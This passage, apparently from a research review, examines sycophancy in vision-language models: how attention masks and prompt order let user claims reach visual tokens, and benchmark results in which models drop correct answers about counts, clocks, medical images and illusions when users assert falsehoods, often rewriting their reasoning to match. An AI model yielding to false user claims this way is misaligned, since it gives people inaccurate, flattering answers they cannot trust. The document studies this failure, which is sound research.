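A probe computes its result from hidden states, so identical states give identical results. A probe trained to read the number of players from the visual tokens will give the same reading with and without a later hint. This would be true whether the model always gives in to users or never does, so the null result is no evidence about how the hint works. Veikherman and colleagues studied the visual tokens of two models with a causal mask. Their method can show that the evidence was available to the rest of the model, but a false claim after the picture could not change its result. If a probe found a difference, the likely cause would be a mistake in the experiment, such as a changed system prompt or a resized picture.

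The null result is also not evidence about the fusion layers. The hint cannot change the keys and values of the visual tokens, but it can change the query at a text position. Suppose that three visual tokens each represent one player, and the hint shifts the attention weights on them from 1/3 each to 1/2, 1/2 and 0. The text position then receives nothing from the third player's token, even though that token's vector is unchanged. The changed-processing account requires only this kind of shift, and changes in question format do move attention in the middle layers.

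This arrangement resembles Pylyshyn's account of vision. Words that come after the image cannot change the visual tokens, but they can affect which visual information is selected and everything after that. The objection that his argument covers too little of perception also applies here, since the model may not work out the number of players until the text positions, where the hint can influence the result.

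Pressure in a later message cannot change the hidden states at earlier positions. Suppose the model has answered "three" and the user replies, "No, there are only two." The positions of the original question and of the answer "three" keep their hidden states, so if the model now says "two", the change began during or after the user's reply. The new positions can still draw on the earlier ones, so the first count has not been erased, though the model may fail to use it or may give it less weight than the user's words. A single-message test lacks this advantage if the hint comes before the question, because the question's positions can then draw on the hint.

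### Designs in which words can change the visual tokens

Other designs and other input orders give the user's words more access to the visual tokens, or less.

| Design | Example | Text before the picture | Text after the picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sequence with a causal mask | Qwen3-VL, LLaVA-1.5 | Can change visual tokens | Cannot |
| Causal mask, but two-way attention within the picture | Gemma 3 | Can | Cannot |
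| Full attention over picture and prompt | PaliGemma | Picture always comes first | Can |
| Connector that takes the instruction as input | InstructBLIP | Can | Can |
| Separate cross-attention layers | Llama 3.2 11B | Cannot | Cannot |

In an ordinary causal model, a user's claim can affect the visual tokens that come after it. If someone types "Here are both players" and then attaches the photograph, every visual token has access to those words, provided that the software keeps that order. Showing the photograph again after the claim has a similar effect. The first copy's states stay the same, but the second copy's visual tokens can draw on the claim and on the whole first copy.

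PaliGemma, another open model from Google, applies the causal mask only to its answer. Beyer, Steiner and colleagues (*PaliGemma*, 2024) wanted the image tokens to "lookahead" at the task and update their states accordingly, because the model was so small. In the larger PaliGemma2-10B, Shanbhag and colleagues found that image tokens gave more than half of their attention to text. This does not show that the words changed what the image tokens' states encode about the picture, and some of that attention may go to tokens without content, such as the marker that opens the text.

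Wang and colleagues regard it as a flaw that the visual tokens in causal models don't change with the question. They argue that a model asked to count cars should be able to use that question while processing the picture. They changed the mask so that Mᵢⱼ is also 0 when i is an image position and j is a position in the question, and fine-tuned models with it. Scores rose by an average of 6.2% across 12 benchmarks and three language models. However, this mask also lets false claims in the user's question affect the visual tokens.

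InstructBLIP, from Salesforce, feeds the user's words into the connector. Dai, Li and colleagues (2023), in *InstructBLIP*, use a small network called a Q-Former as the connector. It starts from a fixed set of learned vectors, which exchange information with the words of the instruction and draw on the encoder's output to become the visual tokens. *BLIP-2* (2023), which describes the model's predecessor, had already used this method when training on questions about pictures. The words affect what the Q-Former selects from the encoder's output, but not the output itself. When Dai and colleagues withheld the instruction from the Q-Former, one version's accuracy on a set of video questions fell from 52.2% to 36.8%, though on a set of picture questions it fell by only one point.

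A false claim might do more lasting damage in such a model than in a causal one. InstructBLIP's Q-Former passes on only 32 vectors, and the language model has no other access to the picture. If the words "two players" led the Q-Former to leave out the third player, no later layer could recover him. *Query-adaptive Recurrent Tokenization* (2026) uses the question to set the number of visual tokens as well as their content.

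Some recent image encoders also take text as input. *Text-Guided Semantic Image Encoder* (Thirukovalluru, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes a design from Meta in which the image patches can draw on the words of the question in every layer. At two model sizes, models with this encoder scored 1.5 and 1.3 points higher than the same models given equal extra training without it. They also did well when the encoder received a generic question, so part of the gain probably came from the training rather than from the particular words.

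In Llama 3.2 11B, no information passes from the text positions to the visual vectors, so the vectors would be the same even if the hint came before the picture. A causal mask guarantees this only when the hint comes after the picture. When Llama changed its answer from three to two in the football example, the hint therefore cannot have altered the visual vectors. It must have changed either what the text positions drew from the picture or what the model did with that information afterwards. The same conclusion holds for Janus-Pro if the hint came after the photograph.

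Outsiders cannot check these points for the closed models behind products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The developers generally do not publish the attention mask, whether the encoder or the connector takes text, or the exact sequence the software assembles from a conversation. The software may also process a picture again in a later turn without telling the user. Abhinandan and colleagues cite prompting guides for Gemini and for GPT-4's vision features that recommend putting the image first. This advice suggests that order matters in those models too, but it does not show which attention mask they use.

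### Putting the question before the picture

Abhinandan and colleagues studied what happens when words do reach the visual tokens by moving a neutral question from after the picture to before it and keeping the rest of the input the same. Accuracy fell in four of the five open models they tested, even though a question that comes first could guide the processing of the picture.

The table gives their results on NaturalBench, which groups two pictures with two questions and gives credit only if a model answers all four combinations correctly. The last two columns give the results for repeating the question after the picture and for giving both the picture and the question twice in the usual order.

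| Model | Question first | Question last | Question on both sides | Picture and question twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 27.0% | 35.1% | 35.0% | 37.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 10.2% | 27.7% | 19.1% | 27.6% |
| InternVL3-8B | 27.6% | 35.5% | 36.5% | 39.3% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.0% | 12.3% | 12.0% | Takes one picture only |
| Gemma-3-27B | 23.2% | 22.6% | 25.3% | 25.5% |

When the question came first, LLaVA-1.5 answered "Yes" to everything. On Winoground, which tests whether models can match similarly worded captions to the right pictures, InternVL3 had the largest loss, at 21 points. Gemma 3 showed no clear difference on any benchmark. It was the largest of the five models and the only one with two-way attention within the picture, so it is unclear from this experiment which of these explains its result.

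Putting the question before the picture changed the visual tokens. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the researchers compared each visual token at layer 18 of 36 with the same token when the model received only the picture. With the question after the picture, the average cosine similarity was 0.91. The question cannot have affected tokens that came before it, and the researchers attribute the difference from 1 to the system prompt, which came before the picture. With the question first, the average fell to 0.86, and the similarity was 0.62 in the most affected patches.

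A lower similarity shows that the states moved, but not what the change represents. Putting either question before the living-room picture moved the visual tokens in almost the same direction, and only about 5% of the change depended on which question it was. That 5% was spread over the whole picture rather than concentrated on the television or the cat. The researchers offer this as an illustration from one image. If this is typical, most of the change comes from putting any question before the picture, regardless of its content.

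Using the logit lens, Abhinandan and colleagues found changes that look more like an effect on content. For a question about whether an adult was chasing a child, some patches decoded to general words such as "boy" and "running" when the image came first, but to "ahead" and "chase" when the question came first. They say that the question steered perception, but a visual token with access to the question can also pick up its words. The lens cannot distinguish a patch that the model now represents as part of a chase from one that carries the same visual content as before plus a trace of the question.

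They attribute the worse answers to the model making too little use of the question when it chose them. The causal mask may explain why. When the question comes last, its positions can gather the relevant details from the picture, and the final position can read the result from them. As Wang and colleagues point out, putting the question first lets the picture's positions draw on the question but prevents the question's positions from drawing on the picture. The final position then has to relate a distant question to a long stretch of visual tokens, with no intermediate text positions that have already combined the two.

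Abhinandan and colleagues studied 150 yes/no items that Qwen3-VL answered correctly when the question came last and wrongly when it came first. Moving the question from last to first lowered the final position's peak attention to the question from 0.148 to 0.068 and raised its peak attention to the image from 0.094 to 0.237. The model settled early on a wrong answer in 41% of cases with the question first, compared with 2% with it last. They chose these items because the order changed the answer, so the figures do not show how common the failure is.

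To test for causes, they used 250 yes/no items not selected by outcome. They blocked the final position's attention to one part of the input at all 36 layers and measured the change in accuracy. With the question last, blocking the question lowered accuracy by 5.6 percentage points and blocking the image did not change it. With the question first, blocking the image lowered accuracy by 9.6 points and blocking the question had almost no effect. Blocking a random stretch of text of the same length had almost no effect in either order.

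The model may still have used the image when blocking it did not lower accuracy, because other text positions could draw on the image and pass the information along. Blocking the question likewise removed only the direct route from it. The experiment is good evidence that the order changes the route, but weaker evidence that the route explains the errors. Accuracy on these items was almost the same with the question first (57.6%) as with it last (58.8%), and the 5.6-point loss amounts to 14 answers.

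Putting the question both before and after the image gives a better test of whether the altered visual tokens caused the errors. The second copy comes too late to affect the visual tokens, so they are identical to those in the question-first run. Yet Qwen3-VL's NaturalBench score rose from 27.0% with the question first to 35.0% with it repeated, about the same as with the question last. The altered tokens must still have contained what the model needed for those extra correct answers. On Winoground, repeating the question gave a higher score (37.5%) than putting it last (31.8%). In Qwen2.5-VL, however, repetition recovered only about half of the loss on NaturalBench. Having the question first still did harm there, possibly because it altered the visual tokens.

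The gain did not come from extra length. Adding up to 120 meaningless tokens to the question-first prompt left Qwen3-VL at about 27%, and extra copies of the picture raised it only to 28%. A short cue after the picture, instead of the full question, gave 29.2%. Repeating both the picture and the question worked best for Qwen3-VL but nearly doubled the input, while repeating only the question lengthened it by about 1%. The repeated text was always a neutral question, so these gains do not show whether repetition would protect a model from a false claim.

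Gupta and Gandelsman (2026), in *Test-Time Training for Modality Order Consistency in Vision-Language Models*, independently found the same failure. Putting the question first lowered scores by 6 to 26 percentage points across three models and three benchmarks. They took questions that InternVL2-8B got right only when the image came first, and copied the hidden state at the final position from the image-first run into the question-first run. Copying this state rarely corrected the answer before layer 17 but often did from layers 18 to 20 onwards.

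Gupta and Gandelsman conclude that the failure arises in a narrow band of middle layers. A more cautious reading is that the successful run has the information for the right answer at its final position by about layer 20, so copying the state from there transfers the answer. The failed run may have gone wrong earlier, at positions they did not replace. They never swapped the visual tokens, so the experiment does not show whether the changes there mattered.

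As a remedy, they briefly trained the language model for each question to give the same answer in the question-first order as in the image-first order. This raised InternVL2's accuracy on one benchmark from 35.5% to 61.5%. Training only layers 5 to 9 worked almost as well as training layers 16 to 20, so this result does not point to a narrow band of layers either. The encoder stayed fixed throughout, so its output already contained enough information for the better answers.

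### From neutral questions to false claims

The questions these researchers moved made no claims about the picture, so their results show that words can alter visual tokens, but not that a false claim would corrupt them. A question such as "How many players are there?" indicates what to look for, and the changes it causes may be useful or harmless. If the false statement "There are two players" came before the photograph of three players, it might weaken the evidence for the third player, or it might add information about the word "two" to visual tokens that still represent all three.

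The closest evidence on misleading words comes from a study of an image encoder, *Steerable Visual Representations* (Ruthardt, Gaur and colleagues, 2026). It added small cross-attention layers to DINOv2 so that image patches could draw on a short text. The test pictures showed kitchens, bathrooms and other scenes with an object edited in, such as a fruit bowl or a rubber duck. Given one picture, the encoder had to find another with the same type of scene and the same object. DINOv2 without text succeeded 44% of the time, while the new encoder succeeded 96% of the time when given a description of the object. When the text described a different object, accuracy fell by 48 points. Wrong text made almost no difference to CLIP and SigLIP, which process pictures without text.

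The 48-point loss left the encoder at about 48% accuracy, slightly above DINOv2 with no text. On average, then, the wrong description removed the benefit of the right one and did little further harm. In some settings, though, accuracy was lower with the wrong text than with none. It was 44% compared with 55% in bathroom scenes, and 34% compared with 48% in street scenes.

Even so, the wrong text specified which object the encoder should look for, without making any claim about what was in the picture. The score also depended on a single vector that summarised the whole picture, so the individual patches may still have represented the neglected object. A direct test would put a false claim before the picture and compare its effect with that of a true claim of the same length. A comparison with no text would not be enough, because Abhinandan and colleagues found that even a system prompt changes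 the visual tokens.

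## What models answer and write under pressure

The causal mask determines which states a later claim can affect, but only experiments can show how often a claim changes the answer. *Have the Vision-Language Models Lost Confidence?* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) introduced MM-SY, the first benchmark for sycophancy in vision-language models. It has 1,500 questions, 150 for each of ten tasks such as counting, naming a colour and saying whether an object is present. The model first chooses one of four answers. If it chooses correctly, the user sends a second message pushing for a particular wrong answer.

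The second message comes in three tones. In the suggestive tone, the user asks whether the model has considered the wrong option. In the euphemistic tone, the user apologises and says the first answer may be problematic. In the strong tone, the user rejects the answer and demands a change. The table shows how often six of the ten models switched to the user's wrong option.

| Model | Suggestive | Euphemistic | Strong | Average |
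|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 99.4% | 94.6% | 89.7% | 94.6% |
| InstructBLIP | 87.0% | 25.7% | 93.7% | 68.8% |
| Gemini | 50.3% | 50.1% | 78.9% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4V | 30.9% | 30.6% | 56.8% | 39.4% |
| BLIP-2 | 46.2% | 34.7% | 33.9% | 38.3% |
| InternLM-XComposer2 1.8B | 33.3% | 20.2% | 33.0% | 28.8% |

All ten models date from 2023 or 2024, so the rates are mainly of historical interest, but some patterns are still useful. No tone worked best on every model. GPT-4V was especially weak at defending correct counts, dropping them in 81% of cases after a strong demand. In both families that Li and colleagues tested at two sizes, the larger model gave way more often. Repeating the claim for up to five rounds raised the rate by less than five percentage points.

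The results also complicate the idea that training on human approval makes models sycophantic. LLaVA-1.5 changed its answer under pressure about 95% of the time, although its language model had received no such training. InstructBLIP, which is BLIP-2 with added training in following instructions, changed its answer far more often than BLIP-2 did. Some of this may be obedience rather than sycophancy, because one of the strong messages tells the model that it must change its answer to the wrong option.

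In one example, models that had counted three people on a pedestrian crossing agreed with a user who saw none there. One explained that the people were "not actually on the pedestrian crossing yet". The reply doesn't show that the model processed the picture differently, even though it reads like a second look.

### Newer models and true hints

PENDULUM, the source of the football example, also gives models true hints. The table shows accuracy under each condition. The last column is the share of correct answers to the neutral question that became wrong after the false hint.

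| Model | Neutral question | True hint | False hint | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 73% | 81% | 73% | 7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71% | 82% | 67% | 11% |
| Qwen-VL-Max | 65% | 80% | 50% | 26% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 52% | 61% | 46% | 25% |
| Janus-Pro 7B | 48% | 69% | 28% | 48% |

GPT-5 lost the fewest answers, but its accuracy figures with a false hint should be read with caution. Rahman and colleagues report figures identical to those for a neutral question in all six image categories, which may be a copying error.

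The hints mattered most on visual puzzles, such as working out the number of a parking space under a car. Qwen-VL-Max solved 43% of these with a neutral question, 100% with a true hint and 3% with a false one, so it seems to have taken the user's answer almost every time. Llama's errors were less consistent. On 6% of all questions, it was right with the neutral question and the false hint but wrong with the true one, so some of its changes probably had little to do with the hint's content.

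Doctors and students might put similar pressure on a medical model. *Benchmarking and Mitigate Sycophancy in Medical Vision-Language Models* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2025) assembled 5,000 questions about medical images and applied seven kinds of pressure to the ones each model had answered correctly. These included corrections from experts, appeals to what colleagues had chosen, and doubts about whether the image was intact. Averaged over the seven kinds, models abandoned between 26.67% and 80.26% of their correct answers. Rates for medical questions in general are probably lower, because Guo and colleagues aimed to draw 70% of their questions from those on which models were easiest to sway.

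False text can still have a large effect on newer models. *Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.1 adopted the false text accompanying pictures of abnormal scenes or objects in 92.0% of cases, while a Qwen3 model did so in 14.2%. Because the pictures were abnormal, their conflict with the models' prior expectations may have added to the text's effect.

Models also accept a user's claim more easily when it is about a picture than when it is about a written description of the same content. *Pointing to a Llama and Call it a Camel* (2025) compared the two by replacing a photograph with a sentence such as "An image of a boy wearing a blue shirt." The paper attributes part of the difference to models being less confident about images. A general tendency to agree with users would affect both versions, so the difference favours the no-settled-answer account, in which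 a user's claim has more influence when the evidence against it is weak.

### Illusions and what models have read about them

Visual illusions are harder to use as a test with models than with people because famous illusions and their explanations are common in training data. In *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) studied conflicts between this prior knowledge and the image, without a false claim from a user. They altered 27 classic illusions so that, for example, two circles that are equal in the original differed in size.

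GPT-5 was right about 91.72% of the originals and 4.45% of the altered pictures. To see how much of the drop came from the illusion, the researchers made the same alterations to control pictures without the surrounding elements that cause it. There GPT-5 fell from 96.55% to 52.24%. The ratio of the two drops is

R = (91.72 − 4.45) / (96.55 − 52.24) = 1.97

Sun and colleagues interpret a ratio above 1 as a sign that memory overrides the picture. But GPT-5 also failed on nearly half of the altered controls, so it had trouble detecting some of the differences. They attribute Qwen2.5-VL-3B's ratio of 0.13 to weak visual processing.

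*Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder* (Watanabe, 2026) tests whether instructions change models' answers about 25 illusions. Each illusion has a normal version, a reversed version and a control. The reversed version moves the illusion to the other side or, for yes/no questions, shows another form of it. The control removes the elements that produce the illusion. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, for example, the reversed version swaps the tails on the two lines and the control has no tails. Four new drawings of each version gave 300 images.

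Watanabe asked about every image at eight levels of instruction. At the lowest level, the user says something false, for example that the bottom line is slightly longer when the illusion makes the top one look longer, and then asks which line looks longer. The next three levels are a neutral question about how the lines look, a warning not to be fooled, and a question about which line is actually longer. At the last four levels, the user again asks how the lines look, after telling the model that the picture is an illusion, what kind it is, what it is called, or that the lines are equal.

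Two Anthropic models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, answered with thinking (reasoning written before the answer) on and off. "Off" meant the lowest setting each model accepts. With three wordings of each instruction and 16 repetitions, the models gave 460,800 answers.

| Model and thinking | Illusion answers to the physical question | Illusion answers after hearing the truth | D after hearing the truth | Illusions with an effect that depended on the picture |
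|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku, off | 13% | 71% | 0.55 | 6 of 25 |
| Haiku, on | 3% | 81% | 0.77 | 14 of 25 |
| Sonnet, off | 0.4% | 89% | 0.81 | 13 of 25 |
| Sonnet, on | 0.6% | 87% | 0.85 | 16 of 25 |

When Watanabe asked about physical fact, both models almost always avoided the illusion answer, except when Haiku ran without thinking. Illusion answers returned when it asked about appearance. Only the warning made them less common on these questions, and telling the model that the lines were equal did not remove them.

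The third results column corrects for a habit of naming one side. Asking "Even so, which line looks longer?" invites the model to choose a line, and a model might always choose the top one. D is the share of answers on the illusion's side among those that name a side:

D = n(illusion side) / [n(illusion side) + n(other side)]

A model that always answers "top" scores 0.5 because the reversed version moves the illusion. Haiku without thinking scored close to 0.5, so most of its illusion answers carry little information about the pictures. For yes/no questions, Watanabe subtracted the rate of illusion answers on the controls from the rate on the illusions.

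The controls showed that several answers came from recognising a figure. The Ouchi pattern appears to move when people look at it, but its control version does not. Yet in at least 94% of cases, both models said that the control moved or shimmered. The notched discs of the Kanizsa figure normally suggest a triangle, and the models also reported one in at least 90% of that figure's controls. In a check before the main experiment, summaries of the models' thinking included the illusion's name and its typical answer before the models answered.

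A user's false claim affected answers differently on control and illusion images. When Sonnet named a side on a control image, it chose the one the user had named about 84% of the time. On the illusion images, 81% to 87% of the answers that named a side contradicted the user and matched the illusion. Haiku's answers without thinking are poor evidence about this difference because it tended to contradict the user on the controls too, perhaps because it treated "even so" as a cue to disagree.

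Sonnet's results are consistent with a model that weighs the user's claim against what the picture suggests. Two plain equal lines give it no reason to prefer either, so the claim can determine its answer. But the correct answer on those controls is "same", and the 84% excludes all "same" answers, so it doesn't show how often the claim led Sonnet away from a correct answer.

A person who measures the lines and reports that they still look unequal is describing an experience, but a model could give the same answers from a description it learned in training. In explanations of the Müller-Lyer illusion, the lines are commonly described as equal, and the one with outward-pointing tails as looking longer. A model that recognises the figure and finds those tails can answer "same" when asked about physical length and name that line when asked about appearance. Telling the model that the lines are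 equal does not change its answers, because the description already includes that fact. Swapping the tails changes which line it names, because the description identifies the line by its tails, not its position. The model can also use the description to reject the user's false claim.

New drawings do not rule out that the models used learned descriptions of the illusions, because a description applies to any drawing of the figure. The models detected real differences of 10% in control images, but they could still have used learned descriptions for the illusions. Watanabe accepts that the data cannot separate the two explanations. The result for the Ponzo illusion, in which converging lines make one of two equal bars look longer, is hard to explain with a simple version of the learned-description account. This illusion is famous too, yet Sonnet showed no consistent preference for the bar that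 the illusion makes look longer. Sonnet may have learned the description but failed to apply it to the drawing.

A better test would measure the size of the illusion, because a sentence the model learned in training usually gives an illusion's direction but not its size. If the tails make one line look 13% longer to the model, shortening that line by about 12% should make the two look equal. Testing illusions that nobody has described in print would also help.

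### When the written reasoning changes too

*Talked Out of the Truth* tested how five models that reason in writing respond to a user's false claim. The questions came from four datasets, which cover analogue clock reading, pathology images, mathematical figures and pictures that may invite racial stereotypes. The researchers kept only the questions that a model had answered correctly without pressure. They put the claim either in the question or in a second message, after the model had answered. The table gives the share of answers that changed to the user's wrong answer.

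| Model | Claim with the question | Claim after the model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 4 | 59.6% | 54.5% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 43.4% | 44.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.1% | 51.2% |
| Grok 4.2 Reasoning | 36.9% | 10.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 17.0% | 23.6% |

All five kinds of pressure named the same wrong answer. Simply stating it ("The answer is ...") had the largest effect. When this statement came with the question, models followed it 57.9% of the time on average, compared with 45.1% for a self-declared expert and 39.8% for a claimed consensus. Users who said they believed the answer, or were absolutely convinced of it, had less influence. When the researchers tried other wordings, the plain statement still had the largest effect on average, followed by the expert's claim.

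This order is odd if the models mainly favor answers that please a person, because the plain statement is the only one that mentions nobody. It fits better with Shapira and colleagues' finding that language models also follow false claims from sources other than the user. The models may treat a plain statement next to the question as part of the information supplied with it.

Three language models judged whether the written reasoning had also shifted toward the user's claim, and they agreed well with human raters. The reasoning and the answer nearly always shifted together. The answer sided with the user while the reasoning stayed free of the user's influence in no more than 0.5% of cases. Very few of these cases therefore fit a simple version of the misreport account, in which the model writes down what it sees and then agrees with the user only in its final answer.

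For each shift, the judges also chose the category of the first sentence that moved toward the user's answer. On the clock questions, 86% to 100% of the shifts began where the model described the picture, depending on the model. On the stereotype questions, 64% to 100% began where the model acknowledged the user's view. Shifts on the pathology questions were more often split between the two.

The clock result rests on only 9 to 17 questions that passed the selection for four of the models, and one for Mistral. Human raters often disagreed with one another and with the judges about where a shift began. Their agreement scores (Cohen's κ) were between 0.28 and 0.48, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The clock task also made this kind of shift likely, because the researchers produced most of the wrong times by swapping the hour and minute hands. A model could therefore reach the user's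 answer by describing the long hand as the short one.

Even a reliable finding of this kind would be about what the model reports. A model writes that the short hand points to nine in the same way it writes its final answer, one token at a time from the last position, with the user's claim already in the input. The claim can make "nine" more likely in a description, just as it can make "two" more likely as a count. The hidden states may still carry the correct position of the hand, and if the claim came after the picture, the visual tokens are unchanged. But once the model has written the wrong description, that description becomes input for everything that follows and can cause further errors.

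The researchers tested that last effect by replacing the reasoning a model wrote under pressure with the correct reasoning it wrote in the neutral run. The picture and the user's claim stayed in the input, and the model wrote only a new answer. They ran the test on the three models that allowed the replacement, using the hardest cases, in which a model had given in to all five kinds of pressure.

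On MathVision, the set of mathematical figures, restoring the correct reasoning corrected 79.2% of 144 answers. It corrected almost all of Gemini's and Grok's answers but only half of GPT-5.4 Mini's. The written reasoning clearly influences the answer, but it may not have helped the models use the picture again. A correct solution normally ends by stating or implying the answer, which the models could have copied. Removing the conclusion from the restored text, or hiding the picture, would help separate these possibilities.

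The same replacement corrected only 31.4% of 102 answers on the pathology questions. In the rest, the model still gave the wrong answer despite being given its own correct reasoning. A claim can therefore change the answer without first changing the written description, at least when researchers supply the description. Recovery was again lowest for the plain statement, at 39.6% across both datasets, compared with 62% to 67% for the other kinds of pressure.

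### Models that crop and zoom

Some models can request a crop of a picture while they reason and receive it as a new image. This gives a user's claim another way to affect what the model takes in, because the claim can change which pixels the encoder processes. After the hint that there are two players, for example, a model might zoom in on the two in front and never inspect the third.

Input order also matters. *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection* (2026) describes a system that returns an enlarged crop of the image in a new message after the original question. In a model with an ordinary causal mask, the crop's visual tokens can therefore attend to the user's words. The model can also label its request, and the system repeats that label when it returns the crop. If the model copied a false description into the label, it would read that description again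 beside the new image.

*LiveGeo* (2026), a benchmark in which models locate places with maps and street images, includes a case that shows how a wrong premise can steer a search. Claude Opus 5 misread a street number while looking for a café. It later retrieved and inspected the right café but kept searching based on the misread number. The model made this mistake without any false claim from a user.

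It is less certain that the crops influence the answers much. *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking* (2025) tested this by altering either the images or the text in the reasoning of two cropping models, DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner, while keeping the other fixed. *Thinking With Tools, Not With Pixels* (2026) collects results of this kind. In one, replacing the images with noise lowered performance by 0.52%, whereas corrupting the text lowered it by 13.09%. In another, only 57% of the crops contained the object in question.

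*Thinking With Tools, Not With Pixels* also compared a model trained with real crops to one that received only a note saying the system had skipped the image. The model that received only the note did at least as well. *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use* (2026) likewise found that the returned images often had no causal effect on the answer.

These experiments changed the images or the reasoning but not the user's message, so they don't show how a false claim affects the choice of crop. If crops matter as little as the results suggest, a claim that changes the crop may still cause most of its errors through the text. A useful experiment would record which regions a model inspects with and without the claim, then keep the claim in the prompt but give the model the crops from the run without it.

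### Sensitivity, criterion and lucky guesses

Most of these tests start from questions that the model answered correctly and then push it towards a wrong answer. Some of the correct answers will have been guesses. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 94 of the 150 pathology questions correctly, and all of them were yes/no questions. Suppose it knew k of the answers and guessed the rest with even odds:

k + (150 − k)/2 = 94, so k = 38

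On that assumption, 56 of the 94 correct answers were lucky guesses, and dropping a guess does not mean the model abandoned something it saw. But guessing cannot explain the whole effect. When the claim came in a second message, the model dropped 95.5% of its correct answers, or about 90 of the 94, so it must have known at least 34 of the answers it dropped.

The same selection makes it impossible to calculate d′ and c, because the user's claim is never true. In the pathology test, the user always gave the opposite of the correct yes-or-no answer, so a model that followed every claim and a model that misread every picture would both have been wrong every time.

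PENDULUM includes true hints as well as false ones, so we can roughly estimate d′, which measures how well a model distinguishes the two. If we count agreement with a hint as a "yes", the hit rate H is the accuracy with a true hint. The false-alarm rate F is at most the error rate with a false hint, because some of those errors may not match the hint. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, H is 0.82 and F is at most 0.33, so d′ is at least 1.36. For Qwen-VL-Max, d′ is at least 0.84. Both models were therefore using the picture, or what they had learned about such scenes, when they accepted or rejected a hint. For Janus-Pro 7B, H is 0.69 and F could be as high as 0.72, so the figures are compatible with a model that accepts true and false hints equally often.

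These values measure how well the models judged hints, not whether the hints made the pictures harder to tell apart. Testing that would require the same measure without a hint. *Represented but misread* (2026) made a similar comparison for text. Language models judged whether AI had written a passage, after reading that either 20% or 80% of the passages came from AI. Excluding comparisons where the models gave nearly the same answer every time, the stated share reliably changed c in all 14 remaining comparisons and d′ in three.

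Pressure can also shift the criterion to an extreme. In *Moral Sycophancy in Vision Language Models*, Rabby, Papon and colleagues (2026) disputed the moral judgements that 13 models had made about images. Qwen2-VL-2B at first called about half of the images in one dataset morally wrong. After the user disagreed, it called 99.92% of all the images in that dataset morally wrong, regardless of its first answers. The model had stopped distinguishing between the images, which would be missed if each change were counted as agreement with the user. Because these were moral judgements, they are also weak evidence of whether the model had misread what the images showed.

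Varying the visual evidence gradually would tell researchers more than a single yes/no comparison. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) measures how often a language model answers yes as the evidence grows stronger. The steepness of the curve corresponds to d′, and the point where the model switches from no to yes corresponds to c. In the football example, researchers could hide more and more of the third player and ask whether there are three, with and without the user's claim. A flatter curve with the claim would mean that the answers depend less on the picture. If the claim only moved the curve sideways, the result would be as ambiguous as a change in c.

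## Whether the correct visual content is still inside the model

When a model answers "two" about a photograph of three players, its hidden states may still distinguish that photograph from one with two players. Researchers usually test this with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict one fact from those states.

### Training and checking a probe

Suppose researchers want to know whether a model's states distinguish two players from three. They collect several hundred photographs of each kind, run the model on all of them with the same neutral question, and save the hidden state h at one position and layer. They leave the model unchanged and train only the probe, often a logistic regression:

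p(three) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·h + b)))

Training adjusts the weights w and the offset b until p is high for photographs with three players and low for the others. If the probe then does much better than chance on new photographs, the states differ consistently between the two kinds of photograph, as the working definition of perceiving requires. Researchers prefer simple probes because a large network could count the players itself from the visual detail in the states, even if the model never did.

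A hidden state holds thousands of numbers, so a probe can fit its training examples by accident. Hong and Quan checked for this when they trained probes to tell ordinary pictures from black ones. They took 1,000 states from ordinary pictures, randomly labelled half 0 and half 1, and trained the same kind of probe. Its accuracy on new examples stayed between 45% and 53% in every layer of three models, while the real probe reached at least 99%, so the high score was not an artefact of the method. However, a black picture differs from an ordinary one in almost every respect, and we cannot tell from this check which difference the real probe detected.

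A probe can also pick up something that merely accompanies the fact. Photographs with three players may contain less visible grass, for instance. Pang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models*, controlled for such cues with pictures of Go boards. They placed black stones at random and added a varying number of white ones, so that the total area of the stones did not give away the number of black ones. They trained a small model to count up to 49 stones in pictures and up to 99 characters in text. Their probe judged for each patch whether it held a black stone, and they added up the results:

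N = Σᵢ f(zᵢ)

Here zᵢ is the encoder's vector for patch i, and f is 1 if the probe detects a black stone and 0 if not. The probe was trained only on boards with up to 49 stones, but its totals stayed nearly exact up to 120. The model itself counted perfectly up to 49 and miscounted nearly every larger board. These errors came from unfamiliar quantities and involved no user pressure.

The result shows that the encoder represented the stones separately, but not that the model had a total, because the researchers did the adding. Each stone was also the size of one patch, whereas football players overlap and spread over many patches. A comparison task gives some evidence that the model had information about the total. When Pang and colleagues asked whether a board and a string of text contained the same number of items, the model answered correctly more than 70% of the time for boards with 50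 to 99 stones, compared with 50% for guessing.

For a study of user framing, the most serious confound is the number in the user's own sentence, which a probe at a text position may pick up. One remedy is to vary the number in the sentence independently of the number in the picture. Another is to remove from the states whatever the text alone can predict. If that information lies along a single direction u of length one, the corrected state is

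h′ = h − (u·h)u

*Senses Wide Shut* (2026), a study of models that process sound, pictures and text, applied this kind of correction to probes that detected misleading inputs. The probes lost only one to four percentage points of accuracy, so most of the signal they used did not depend on the wording, though the evidence was weaker for sound than for pictures. The models' own answers, however, identified at most 16.2% of the misleading inputs.

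### Why a model may not use what a probe can read

A probe can use any direction in the hidden state, but the model's later layers have fixed weights and may not respond to that direction. Let v be the difference between the average state for three players and the average state for two. If a later layer multiplies its input by a matrix A, then adding v to the input changes the result by Av. When Av is zero, adding v doesn't change that layer's output, even though a probe can use v to distinguish two players from three perfectly.

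To show that a model uses a state, researchers have to change the state and see whether the answer changes. Pang and colleagues masked the states of one to five patches where their probe had found black stones, and the model's count fell by exactly the number of patches masked. They ran this check only on boards with up to 49 stones, where the model counted correctly, so the result does not show that the model used those states on the boards it got wrong. Zhang changed states in runs where the model failed, but this had almost no effect on the answers.

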